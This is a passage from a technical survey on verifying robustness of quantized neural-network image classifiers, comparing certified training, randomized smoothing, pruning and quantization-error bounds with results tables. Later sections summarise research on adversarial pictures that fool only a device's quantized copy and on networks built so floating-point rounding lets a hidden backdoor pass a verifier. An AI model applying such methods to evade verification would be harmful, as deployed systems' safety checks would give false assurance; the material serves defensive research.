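The finished network may still have bounds that overlap for some images. Lechner and colleagues therefore add a complete verification procedure, which keeps a list of boxes (sets of pictures with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel). The list starts with the whole neighbourhood. For each box, the procedure

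1. computes the output bounds and discards the box if they prove robustness;
2. otherwise searches the box for an adversarial example with a gradient-based attack, and stops if it finds one;
3. otherwise cuts the box in two along the pixel with the widest range and puts both halves on the list.

This splitting must end because a neighbourhood contains finitely many integer images. Lechner and colleagues prove this by squaring the number of images in each waiting box and adding up the squares. Cutting a box of 9 images into 5 and 4 reduces its contribution from 81 to 25 + 16 = 41. The total is a whole number that falls at every step, so it can't fall forever. In the worst case, a box shrinks to a single image, where every radius is zero and the interval calculation is the same as running the network.

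Over the real numbers, a box of images can be split forever without reaching a single image. For example, ReLU(x) − x is always 0 for x between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1 for the whole range, −1/2 for each half and −1/4 for each quarter. The bound never reaches 0, so splitting never proves that the value is at least 0. With integer inputs, splitting eventually reduces each range to one number, and the bound is exactly 0. Splitting also finishes over the reals whenever the margin stays above some positive number throughout the neighbourhood, so the difference matters less than this example may suggest.

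The published procedure has a small gap in how it handles ties. The network resolves a tie in favour of the class with the lower number, but the proof requires the correct class to have a strictly higher score. If a box has been reduced to one picture with a tie that the network resolves correctly, the procedure finds neither a proof nor a counterexample and cannot split the box further. Running the network on that picture and comparing its label with the correct one would fix this.

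Completeness also has little practical effect here, since an MNIST neighbourhood can contain 3⁷⁸⁴ images even at radius 1. With a limit of 20 seconds per image, splitting reduced the share of undecided images at radius 4 from 3.51% to 3.47% on MNIST and from 19.23% to 18.51% on Fashion-MNIST, so the verification results depend almost entirely on the training.

### Gains on grey images and losses on colour

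The table gives the share of images that each method certified, and the figures under "radius 0" are plain accuracy. Lechner and colleagues took the figures for the two bit-vector methods from Henzinger and colleagues' experiments with 6-bit networks.

| Method | MNIST, radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 4 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit-vector method | 97.1% | 92% | 0% | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |
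| Simplified bit-vectors | 97.1% | 99% | 53% | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| QA-IBP, 8 bits | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

(The 99% exceeds the network's accuracy because Henzinger and colleagues checked only part of the test set.)

The improvement at radius 4 is large, but the comparison changes the network, the training and the verifier at once. The older networks had no robustness training, and images on which the solver ran out of time count as failures. QVIP later settled every one of the MNIST images, so the 53% reflects the solver's limits as much as the network's robustness. QA-IBP's own figure for Fashion-MNIST is also a lower bound, and counting the undecided images as robust would raise it to 78.3%.

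The gain in scale is easier to accept, because the convolutional layers alone of the QA-IBP network for MNIST have about 3 million weights, while Henzinger and colleagues' whole network has 52,650 parameters.

On CIFAR-10, the method largely fails. Lechner and colleagues varied the weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small.

| Weight decay | Accuracy | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 4 |
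|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Lechner and colleagues trace the failure to clipping. For a single picture, a neuron's value may be well inside the range that 8 bits can hold, while the interval's ends lie outside it. Both ends then sit on flat parts of the clipping function, where the gradient is zero. The workaround for rounding doesn't apply to clipping, so the gradient gives no information about how to narrow the interval. Larger networks had the same problem, even on MNIST. They suggest number ranges that adapt to the intervals instead of only to the values of ordinary pictures.

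### Training against changes in the weights

Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, get better results on colour images with CACTUS. At each training step, they look for the small change to the weights that does the most harm, and train the network to stay accurate and certifiable despite it, instead of simulating rounding. Rounding to steps of size q moves each weight by at most q/2, so allowing changes of that size to every weight covers the rounded weights.

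They prove that the loss after rounding is no higher than the worst loss within the allowance. The proof assumes that training finds the worst change, but the gradient search only approximates it. It also covers only the rounding of weights, not the rounding after each layer.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as standard accuracy / certified accuracy. SABR is a certified training method for real-valued models. The QA-IBP figures come from Xu and Singh's reproduction.

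| Training | Radius | Before quantization | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.2% / 62.8% | 68.3% / 17.9% |
| QA-IBP | 2/255 | 71.3% / 58.3% | 64.5% / 56.9% |
| CACTUS | 2/255 | 75.8% / 60.7% | 71.2% / 58.3% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.4% / 35.1% | 42.2% / 1.1% |
| QA-IBP | 8/255 | 36.8% / 22.5% | 32.6% / 20.8% |
| CACTUS | 8/255 | 51.3% / 32.7% | 49.4% / 28.8% |

SABR's collapse probably exaggerates how poorly certified training works on a device when it doesn't account for quantization. Storing SABR's network in 16-bit floating point reduced its accuracy at 2/255 from 79.2% to 67.2%, although this normally changes each weight by less than 0.05%. Deleting 70% of the weights did much less damage to the certified accuracy, which stayed at 54.9% or more. The conversion procedure was apparently very harsh, and a more careful one might preserve much more of SABR's robustness.

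The reproduced QA-IBP network also performs far better than the original, which certified only 34.1% of CIFAR-10 images at the smaller radius of 1/255. Either the original did poorly in large part because of its network and number format, or the reproduction differs from it in some other important way.

The size of the allowance involves a trade-off. With a smaller allowance, certified accuracy at 8/255 was 36.3% before quantization but only 16.7% after. The certificates come from α,β-CROWN, which uses real arithmetic. Unless the check also modelled the rounding after each layer, it covers a network with rounded weights and not the exact integer computation.

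### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) use IntRS, an integer version of randomised smoothing, instead of output bounds. IntRS makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them with the 8-bit network and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

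Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes. If p is above one half, the answer is robust within the radius

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and 90,000 of 100,000 votes, p is about 0.897 and R about 0.32. Even a unanimous vote only proves that p is at least 0.99993, which limits R to about 0.95.

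R limits the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by one level out of 255 gives a length of about 0.22, so a certificate with R = 0.25 covers every change that a perturbation radius of 1 allows. IntRS reached a certified accuracy of 61% at R = 0.25, compared with 34.1% for QA-IBP at radius 1. The true gap may be smaller, because the two networks have different architectures and Lin and colleagues' formula for certified accuracy leaves out images on which the method abstains.

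The guarantee is also weaker, because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. Certifying 10,000 images could therefore produce as many as ten false certificates on average. The guarantee applies to the result of the vote, so the device has to run the vote as well.

Standard randomised smoothing needs floating-point numbers to generate the noise. Lin and colleagues instead draw the noise in whole steps and look up Φ⁻¹ in a table. Certified accuracy fell slightly, from 62% to 61% at R = 0.25 and from 44% to 42% at R = 0.5. Their proof seems to assume that the noise has the same distribution in every direction, which is only approximately true on a grid. With noise of about 64 brightness levels, the difference should be negligible.

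The runs are slow. With 100,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image, the integer version took 55.8 seconds on a desktop processor and the floating-point version took 194.4 seconds. On an iPhone 11, the floating-point version took more than eight minutes, so even a version five times faster would need over a minute and a half per image.

A device that only needs an answer can use fewer runs, at the price of abstaining more often:

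| Noisy runs | Correct | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 80% | 0% |

At the desktop speed above, 100 runs take about 0.06 seconds. That is practical for single photographs but hard to justify for a battery-powered camera that classifies every frame.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* that quantizing a network after certifying its vote can invalidate the certificate. They reuse information from the original certificate to certify the modified network with far fewer samples, which makes certification up to 4.1 times faster. *ARQ* uses this technique to certify the many candidates in its search for bit-widths. The search covers ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a scale that no exact method for multi-bit networks has approached.

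### Does pruning help?

Pruning, which sets a network's least important weights to zero, is another common way to shrink a classifier for a device. *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) argues that pruning generally makes robustness easier to certify, because it tightens the bounds and leaves fewer unstable neurons. Le and Cao tested how the effect depends on the share of weights removed in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* (2026).

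They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten on a NASA dataset of Mars images with or without frost. They pruned each network by 10% to 80% and retrained it to the same accuracy, at least 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The table gives the average number of images proved robust at one of the tested radii, with the standard deviation across the ten networks.

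| Weights removed | MNIST, ε = 0.007 | Mars frost, ε = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 77.3 ± 6.0 |
| 20% | 41.6 ± 26.8 | 77.6 ± 7.4 |
| 40% | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 79.8 ± 3.6 |
| 70% | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 82.1 ± 2.1 |
| 80% | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 |

Le and Cao conclude that the best share of weights to prune is 40–50% for MNIST and 70–80% for the Mars images. Their evidence that pruning too much does harm is stronger than their evidence that moderate pruning helps. Removing 80% of the weights clearly hurt on MNIST, but the gain from removing 40% was 5.4 images, far smaller than the standard deviation of 27 to 29. The gain on the Mars images is more convincing at the smallest radius, but it disappears at the largest, where the unpruned and 70% pruned networks both average 39.1.

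If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the Mars radii are also too small to include any other 8-bit picture, since even the largest, 0.0009, is less than a quarter of one brightness level. The networks are not quantized either. Rounding normally keeps the pruned weights at zero but changes the others, so a pruned network, like any other, needs a new proof after quantization.

In a revised version of the paper, retitled *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao focus on how networks that differ only in their random seed vary. On MNIST, the standard deviation is 28.9 points, far more than the largest improvement they found in a survey of papers on certified robustness, which was 9.85 points. None of those papers reported how much its results varied. Le and Cao's networks had no robustness training, so certified training may well give results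 that vary less. Even so, CACTUS's lead of 1.4 points over QA-IBP in certified accuracy at 2/255 is too small to show which method is better.

A developer also can't rely on training many networks and keeping the one with the most certificates, because a network that does well on one set of images may not do well on another. On MNIST, the correlations between results on different sets were at least 0.966, but on the Mars images the correlation fell as low as 0.311.

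## Comparing a quantized classifier with its original

Certified training produces a new network, but many developers only want to shrink a floating-point classifier they have already tested or verified. A proof for the original can fail after quantization, as it did for 2.9% of the digits that Giacobbe and colleagues tested at 8 bits, so these developers need to know how closely the quantized copy matches the original.

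Accuracy is a poor guide to how closely a quantized classifier matches its original. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) quantized three ImageNet classifiers to 8 bits, simulating the rounding during training, and compared each with its original on about 30,000 images.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, 8 bits | Only the original correct | Only the copy correct | Both together |
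|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.1% | 70.1% | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1% |
| MobileNet | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9% |

ResNet50 lost only 2 points of accuracy because the quantized copy corrected 925 of the original's errors, which offset most of the 1,510 new errors it made. The last column understates the disagreement because it leaves out images to which the two networks gave different wrong labels.

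### How a certificate carries over

Let N(x) be the scores of the original and N̂(x) those of the quantized copy, expressed on the same scale. The number δ is a quantization error bound for a region if

|N̂(x′)ₖ − N(x′)ₖ| ≤ δ for every input x′ in the region and every class k.

Suppose a verifier has proved that the original's margin is at least m throughout the region. In the worst case, quantization lowers the score of the correct class by δ and raises the score of the highest-scoring other class by δ. The copy's margin is therefore at least m − 2δ, and the copy predicts the same class if m is greater than 2δ. With m = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the copy's margin is at least 0.2, so the certificate also holds for the copy. With δ = 0.7, the lower bound is −0.2, which doesn't establish whether the copy predicts the same class throughout the region.

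This approach lets the developer use a fast verifier for real-valued models to compute m, so only the difference between the networks needs a method that models rounding. But many verifiers stop once they have shown that the margin is above zero, and the developer needs the actual value of m.

The rule is also stricter than necessary. If quantization raised every score by 0.7, the margin wouldn't change. Bounding the error of the margin itself avoids this problem. In the two-pixel example, that error only had to stay below the proved margin of 2.4, not below half of it.

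### Following the difference through both networks

Computing output bounds for each network separately and subtracting them works badly because, like interval arithmetic, it doesn't account for the two networks' scores depending on the same pixels.

Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, follow the difference from neuron to neuron instead. If the original multiplies an input x by a weight w, and the copy multiplies its slightly different input x̃ by the rounded weight w̃, the products differ by

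w̃·x̃ − w·x = w̃·(x̃ − x) + (w̃ − w)·x.

The first term is the error from the previous layer, and the second comes from rounding the weight. QEBVerif adds up these terms and the difference between the two biases, then allows half a step in either direction for rounding the result.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron has weights of 1.2 and −0.2, which become 1.25 and −0.25. The inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.8 and between 0.2 and 0.6. The copy reads the stored integers as sixteenths and the original reads them as fifteenths, so the copy's inputs are lower from the start, by 0.025 to 0.05 for the first and 0.0125 to 0.0375 for the second. Hidden values have steps of 1/4, so rounding can add or remove 0.125. The lowest possible difference is

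1.25·(−0.05) − 0.25·(−0.0125) + 0.05·0.4 − 0.05·0.6 − 0.125 ≈ −0.194,

and the highest is about 0.133. Rounding the result accounts for most of this range.

The difference then passes through the activation functions. If the original's ReLU passes its value on unchanged and the copy doesn't clip, the difference stays the same. Otherwise, it depends on where each neuron's range lies. The original's range has three possible positions and the copy's has six, so QEBVerif distinguishes 18 combinations. At the output, it bounds the difference between −0.245 and 0.118. Running both networks on all 49 inputs in the region gives differences between −0.152 and 0.002, so the interval is sound but more than twice as wide as necessary.

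Rounding errors of up to half a quantization step add up from layer to layer. QEBVerif therefore also has a symbolic mode, which describes the difference between the two networks with linear functions of the inputs so that more terms cancel.

If the interval is still too wide to prove the desired δ, QEBVerif uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a form of ILP in which some variables may be real numbers. It encodes both networks in one set of constraints and uses the solver Gurobi to search for an input on which they differ by δ or more. This makes the method complete. QEBVerif also adds the intervals for the hidden neurons as extra constraints, which helps with hard cases.

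The table gives the results of the first stage, without the solver, on MNIST networks at 8 bits. For each network, Zhang and colleagues took 30 images with a radius of 3 grey levels and tried to prove error bounds of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which makes 150 tasks.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Proved by separate bounds | Proved by intervals for the difference | Proved in symbolic mode | Average width, symbolic | Average time, symbolic |
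|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 79,500 | 64 | 135 | 136 | 1.02 | 1.4 s |
| 2 × 100 | 89,600 | 0 | 66 | 108 | 2.14 | 2.8 s |
| 3 × 100 | 99,700 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 3.48 | 4.6 s |
| 2 × 512 | 670,000 | 1 | 50 | 128 | 2.39 | 21 s |
| 4 × 1,024 | 4 million | 0 | 0 | 27 | 6.20 | 274 s |

Extra layers loosen the bounds more than extra neurons do. A network with two layers of 512 neurons has almost seven times as many parameters as one with three layers of 100 neurons, but its error intervals are narrower. Using fewer bits also worsens the results. At 4 bits, the symbolic mode proved 35 tasks for the first network and only one for the second.

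If the error of every score lies in the same interval, from l to u, quantization can shrink the margin by at most the interval's width, u − l. For the largest network, the original would typically need a margin above 6.2 for a certificate to still hold after quantization. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the widths with the networks' margins, and their five error bounds are round numbers, so a developer can't tell from the counts how many robustness certificates would still hold.

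For classifiers, QEBVerif checks only the score of the class that the original predicts. This isn't enough to transfer a certificate to the quantized classifier, because a rival class's score could rise there. The first stage already computes an interval for every score, so bounding the other classes' scores at that stage takes little extra computation. If the solver is needed, it would have to run again for each other class.

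### Zonotopes, and rounding and clipping in one step

Debbas and colleagues bound the quantization error with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a fixed centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1 that several neurons can share. If two neurons copy the same pixel, whose value is between 99 and 109, both become 104 + 5ε, where ε is a noise symbol, not the radius. Their difference is then 0, whereas interval arithmetic gave a range of −10 to 10.

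A quantized neuron rounds and then clips. Enclosing each operation separately would introduce two new noise symbols per neuron and add slack twice, so Debbas and colleagues enclose both in a single band. If a neuron's input x lies between −2.5 and 6, and the upper clipping limit is far above that range, their band runs from 0.75x − 0.375 to 0.75x + 1.875, a height of 2.25. Separate enclosures would give a height of about 2.7. They prove that no band with straight parallel edges can be narrower than theirs.

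A second version uses constrained zonotopes, which also restrict the output to its possible range, 0 to 6 in this example. This tightens the bounds but requires solving two linear programs for every output score.

The evidence comes from aircraft collision avoidance, not images. Debbas and colleagues used ten ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits and five radii, for a total of 150 runs around the same input point. A radius of 1 is 1/256 on the scale of the networks' inputs. The table compares the average width of the error intervals with that of QEBVerif's symbolic mode, again without the solver.

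| Radius | Plain zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, symbolic | Time, constrained | Time, QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 0.09 s | 0.42 s |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 0.17 s | 0.49 s |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 | 0.41 s | 0.61 s |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 | 0.54 s | 0.64 s |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 | 0.69 s | 0.66 s |

Plain zonotopes took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Constrained zonotopes were clearly better than QEBVerif at the two smallest radii and clearly worse at radii of 13 and above.

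The likely reason is that Debbas and colleagues analyse the two networks separately, with separate noise symbols, so subtracting one output from the other adds their widths. Even two identical networks would have an error interval much wider than zero. As the radius grows, the result depends more on how much the outputs vary over the region than on how quantization changes them. At radius 19, the zonotope widths differed by less than 0.3% between bit-widths, which fits this explanation. Debbas and colleagues also gave both networks the same noise symbols for the inputs, but the average width barely changed (361.2 compared with 361.1). Most of the slack at large radii therefore seems to come from the activation functions, where the symbols remained separate.

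The ranking may not hold even at small radii, because it comes from a single input point. In their own test, Zhang and colleagues ran the symbolic mode on one ACAS Xu network around five input points. At radius 3, the average width was 2.58 at 6 bits and 0.01 at both 8 and 10 bits. These widths average about 0.9, far below the 8.5 in the table. The two tests also used different networks and averaged different outputs, but the choice of point can evidently matter a great deal. Both methods are sound, so a developer can run both and keep the tighter limit at each end of the range. Even that would be useless at radius 26, because Zhang and colleagues asked for error bounds between 0.05 and 0.4 on networks of this family.

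### Finding every input on which the labels may differ

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) presents CoMPAQt, a system developed at the Technion in Israel. CoMPAQt covers every possible input, whereas a bound for the neighbourhood of a test image may not cover the next picture from the camera. It uses the margin of the quantized copy, which the device already computes.

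For each class c, the bound d_c is the largest margin with which the quantized copy predicts c while the original predicts a different class. If the copy predicts c with a margin above d_c, the original must also predict c. If the margin is d_c or less, the original may or may not predict c. If quantization shifts each score by at most δ on every possible input, d_c can't exceed 2δ.

A small example from the paper shows how the original and the copy can disagree. For an input of 0.7, the original's first score is 0.9·0.7 − 0.63 = 0 and its second score is 0.01, so it chooses the second class. The copy rounds to fifteenths, so the input becomes 11/15 and the weight of 0.9 becomes 14/15. Their product is about 0.684, and subtracting 0.63 leaves 0.054, which rounds to 1/15, or about 0.067. The copy therefore chooses the first class with a margin of 0.057, and d for that class is at least 0.057.

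To compute d_c, CoMPAQt builds a MILP problem:

1. Every pixel may take any value from 0 to 1.
2. The original goes in exactly, with one 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU that can be either on or off.
3. The copy goes in approximately. Exact rounding to b bits would take b such variables per neuron, so CoMPAQt only requires the rounded value to lie within half a step of the unrounded one. It spends one or two variables on clipping.
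4. For each pair of matching neurons, CoMPAQt bounds the difference between original and copy, by propagation and by short solver runs of at most 10 seconds. These bounds become extra constraints.
5. The solver maximises the margin with which the copy answers c while the original scores some other class at least as high.

The approximation in step 3 can make d_c too large but never too small. The same holds if the solver reaches its time limit of 1.5 hours, because it then returns the smallest upper bound it has proved. Linking the two networks in step 4 tightens the bound the most. For a 16-bit network that predicts credit defaults, it reduced the average bound from 5.54 to 0.23.

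The table gives the results for two small MNIST classifiers, one with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and one with two convolutional layers. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen quantized both after training.

| Network | Bits | Average d_c | Test images with a margin above d_c | Test images with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 8 | 1.85 | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Fully connected | 12 | 0.16 | 91.0% | 99.9% |
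| Fully connected | 16 | 0.012 | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| Convolutional | 8 | 6.80 | 15.0% | 99.0% |
| Convolutional | 12 | 0.44 | 94.9% | 99.9% |
| Convolutional | 16 | 0.027 | 99.6% | 99.99% |

At 8 bits, the quantized copy and the original agree on about 99% of the digits, but the bound can confirm this for only about one digit in seven. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen set the scales from training images, as developers commonly do, the share of digits confirmed for the fully connected network fell to 7.1%. One reason the share is so low is that d_c is a worst case over all combinations of 784 pixel values, nearly all of which look like noise and will never reach the device. Another is that the method approximates rounding, and the approximation is loosest at low bit-widths.

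### Correcting the answers that might differ

For inputs whose margin is below the bound, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen propose two corrections. The first keeps the floating-point original and several quantized versions of the network, for example with 8, 12 and 16 bits. Suppose the bounds for the answer c are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits. If the 8-bit version answers c with a margin of 2, the answer is uncertain because the margin is below 10. A margin of 2 would probably be below the 12-bit bound too, so the device skips to the 16-bit version. If the 16-bit version's margin is above its bound, the device returns the answer. Otherwise it runs the original.

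The result always matches the original's label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure computation by the square of the bit-width, counting a 32-bit floating-point number as 24 bits because multiplication mainly involves its significant digits, not its exponent. By this measure, the correction reduced computation 3.8-fold on average across their datasets. For the MNIST networks in the table, starting at 12 bits reduced computation 3.2- to 3.6-fold compared with floating point. Starting at 8 bits saved less because the first run was wasted on most images. A plain 8-bit copy would reduce computation 9-fold.

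These savings apply only to computation. A device that stores 12-, 16- and 32-bit versions needs 60 bits per weight, almost twice the 32 bits needed for the original alone. Many processors also have no 12-bit arithmetic and would have to use 16-bit instructions instead. The correction is therefore much better suited to a phone that needs to save energy than to a microcontroller that is short of memory.

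The second correction uses only low-bit networks. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen train up to three more networks with different random seeds, quantize them, and compute bounds for each. If the first network's margin does not exceed its bound, the device tries the second, and so on. If none does, the device returns the first network's answer with a warning. On the credit data, four 8-bit networks produced a confirmed answer for 99.97% of the test inputs, with little more computation than one 8-bit network needs. They tested this version only on tabular data.

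Under this guarantee, an answer from the second copy provably matches that copy's own original, but the developer tested or verified a different network. Networks that differ only in their random seed can give different labels, so a certificate for the first network doesn't apply to the ensemble.

The first correction does preserve certificates. The corrected system gives every image the same label as the original, even images unlike the training data, so any local robustness proof for the original also applies to it, without a separate m or δ. The correction's overhead hardly changed on digits with added snow, noise or blur. However, the proof treats the original as a real-valued model and assumes that the quantized copy keeps its biases and sums in floating point. A device that uses only integers runs a slightly different copy, which would need its own bounds.

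Rare disagreements can also build up when one answer influences the next input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 flights of 300 seconds with collision-avoidance networks that give an instruction every second. They report average path differences from the original of 72,104 feet for 8-bit networks, 4,669 feet for 16-bit networks and zero for the corrected system. (The figure for 4-bit networks is almost 1.3 million feet, or about 395 kilometres. No airliner covers that distance in five minutes, so these numbers are probably sums over all time steps and not distances between two aircraft.)

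### Pictures that fool only the device

Attackers can also exploit rounding. Hao and colleagues consider an attacker trying to fool the copies on phones and cameras while the original on the company's server still classifies the picture correctly. A large company may maintain thousands of versions for different hardware, so its engineers typically test suspicious pictures only on the original. If the original classifies the picture correctly, they may conclude that nothing is wrong.

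The attack was tested on 8-bit copies of the three ImageNet networks, using 3,000 pictures that every model classified correctly and a maximum change of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The attack succeeds only if the copy misclassifies the changed picture and the original still classifies it correctly. The ranges cover the three networks.

| Attack | Success |
|---|---|
| Attacker has both models | 92.3–97% |
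| Attacker has only the device copy | 71.1–96.2% |
| Attacker has neither model | 30.3–77.2% |
| Ordinary attack on the device copy, for comparison | 30.2–50.9% |

The second row matters most in practice, because anyone who owns the phone or camera may be able to extract its copy. Trying not to fool the original makes the attack on the copy only slightly less successful. The attack with both models fooled the device copy in 95.1% to 97.0% of cases, compared with 98.4% to 98.7% for the ordinary attack.

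Hao and colleagues also attacked a model that recognized the faces of 150 people. Its 8-bit copy ran in the software format that phones use. The original was 99.4% accurate and the copy 99.0%, yet the attack succeeded on 98% of the pictures. These differences between the models are unintended by-products of rounding.

If the original's margin is above 2δ throughout the neighbourhood, no such picture exists there. Ordinarily trained networks rarely have a positive margin throughout a radius of 8/255, so a smaller δ alone wouldn't help them. A confident answer from the copy isn't a sign of safety either. In one example, the copy identified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the original recognised Cage with 93.4%. If the percentage comes from the usual softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, 95.7% means a margin of at least 3.1. CoMPAQt's bound for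 that class would have to be at least as large, and the device would have to recheck every answer of that class with a margin below the bound.

Adversarial training of the original makes the attack much less effective at fooling the quantized copy alone. On a ResNet50 trained this way, the ordinary attack fooled the copy but not the original in 10.5% of cases, and the best setting of the new attack raised that by about 10 percentage points. But the copy still classified only about 22% of the attacked pictures correctly. The training mostly made the two models fail on the same pictures, which lets engineers reproduce the error on the server. For networks without such training, they would have to test a suspicious picture on the exact version used on the device.

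## Verified networks that behave differently on the device

Two machines can run the same version of a classifier on the same picture and still compute different scores. A model file lists the layers and their weights, but it usually does not specify how a processor carries out the sums. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the widely used exchange format ONNX, for example, does not necessarily prescribe the order of the operations. In floating-point arithmetic that order can change the result, so a property proved for the file may not hold on the device.

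### Two kinds of soundness

Rounding affects a proof through both the verifier's calculations and the network's. If the verifier always rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, they contain the score that exact arithmetic would give, so the verifier is sound for the real-valued model. To be sound for the deployed network, the verifier must also have bounds that contain every score the device's arithmetic can produce. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), many well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, assume real arithmetic for both their own calculations and the network's.

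A short sum is enough to separate the two kinds of soundness. A 64-bit floating-point number can hold every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that it can hold only the even ones. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 therefore rounds back to 2⁵³, which gives

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Neither machine has made a mistake, since both have followed the floating-point standard.

*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) shows how this affects a verifier's bounds when the numbers to add are 2⁵³, 1 and 1.

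| Order | Result in 64-bit arithmetic | Exact result | Bounds with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

If a verifier adds in the second order, its bounds are exact for the real-valued model, but a device that adds in the first order computes 2⁵³, which lies outside them. Checking every order is impractical because three numbers can be added in three ways, but ten can be added in more than 34 million, and a single neuron may add thousands.

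### Networks that react to their environment

An attacker can deliberately build a network that behaves well where it is verified and misbehaves elsewhere. Szász and his colleagues presented such networks at the ICML conference in 2025. The networks contain small calculations whose result depends on the machine, so the verifier can get a harmless result while the device gets a different one. Some of these calculations depend on the order of addition and others on the precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, calculated from left to right, is 0 with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 1 with 64-bit ones.

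The 2025 work claims that every sound verifier its authors knew of provably gives misleading results for such networks. These include verifiers that use bound propagation and round their bounds correctly, so implementing the same method better wouldn't help. The verifier's result is correct, but for a different computation from the one the device runs.

An earlier attack from the University of Szeged exploited rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built small networks for which MIPVerify, a complete verifier, reported that no misclassified input existed, although one did. MIPVerify passes its constraints to an optimisation program, which rounds numbers as it calculates, in an order the user can't control. The attack succeeded with all three programs they tried, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and at every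 setting of the simplest network. They also showed how such a network could hide a backdoor in an ordinary digit classifier.

A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues don't regard it as a general defense because they expect other numerical attacks to be possible. They argue more broadly that verification should cover the network as a machine computes it, with floating-point numbers added in any order. By that standard, solving the real-valued problem more exactly is the wrong goal.

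### Honest networks

A trained classifier doesn't normally compute sums like 2⁵³ + 1, where double-precision rounding drops the 1. Its rounding errors are usually tiny compared with its margins, so it takes some effort to construct a case where they change the predicted class.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. From each dataset, they took 32 pictures for which MIPVerify had proved the network robust. They dimmed each picture until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched its neighbourhood for a picture that the network misclassified when run. They repeated the search for five ways of computing the same convolutions, all available in PyTorch.

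| Method of computing the convolutions | MNIST, false proofs out of 32 | CIFAR-10, false proofs out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of the 82 false proofs. The weights were the same in every row, so whether a "proved" image was safe depended on which software routine ran.

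These counts don't estimate how often proofs fail in normal use, because the dimming placed every picture at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Both the dimming and the search relied on changes of around one ten-millionth of the brightness range. A camera that records 256 brightness levels can't produce such pictures except by coincidence.

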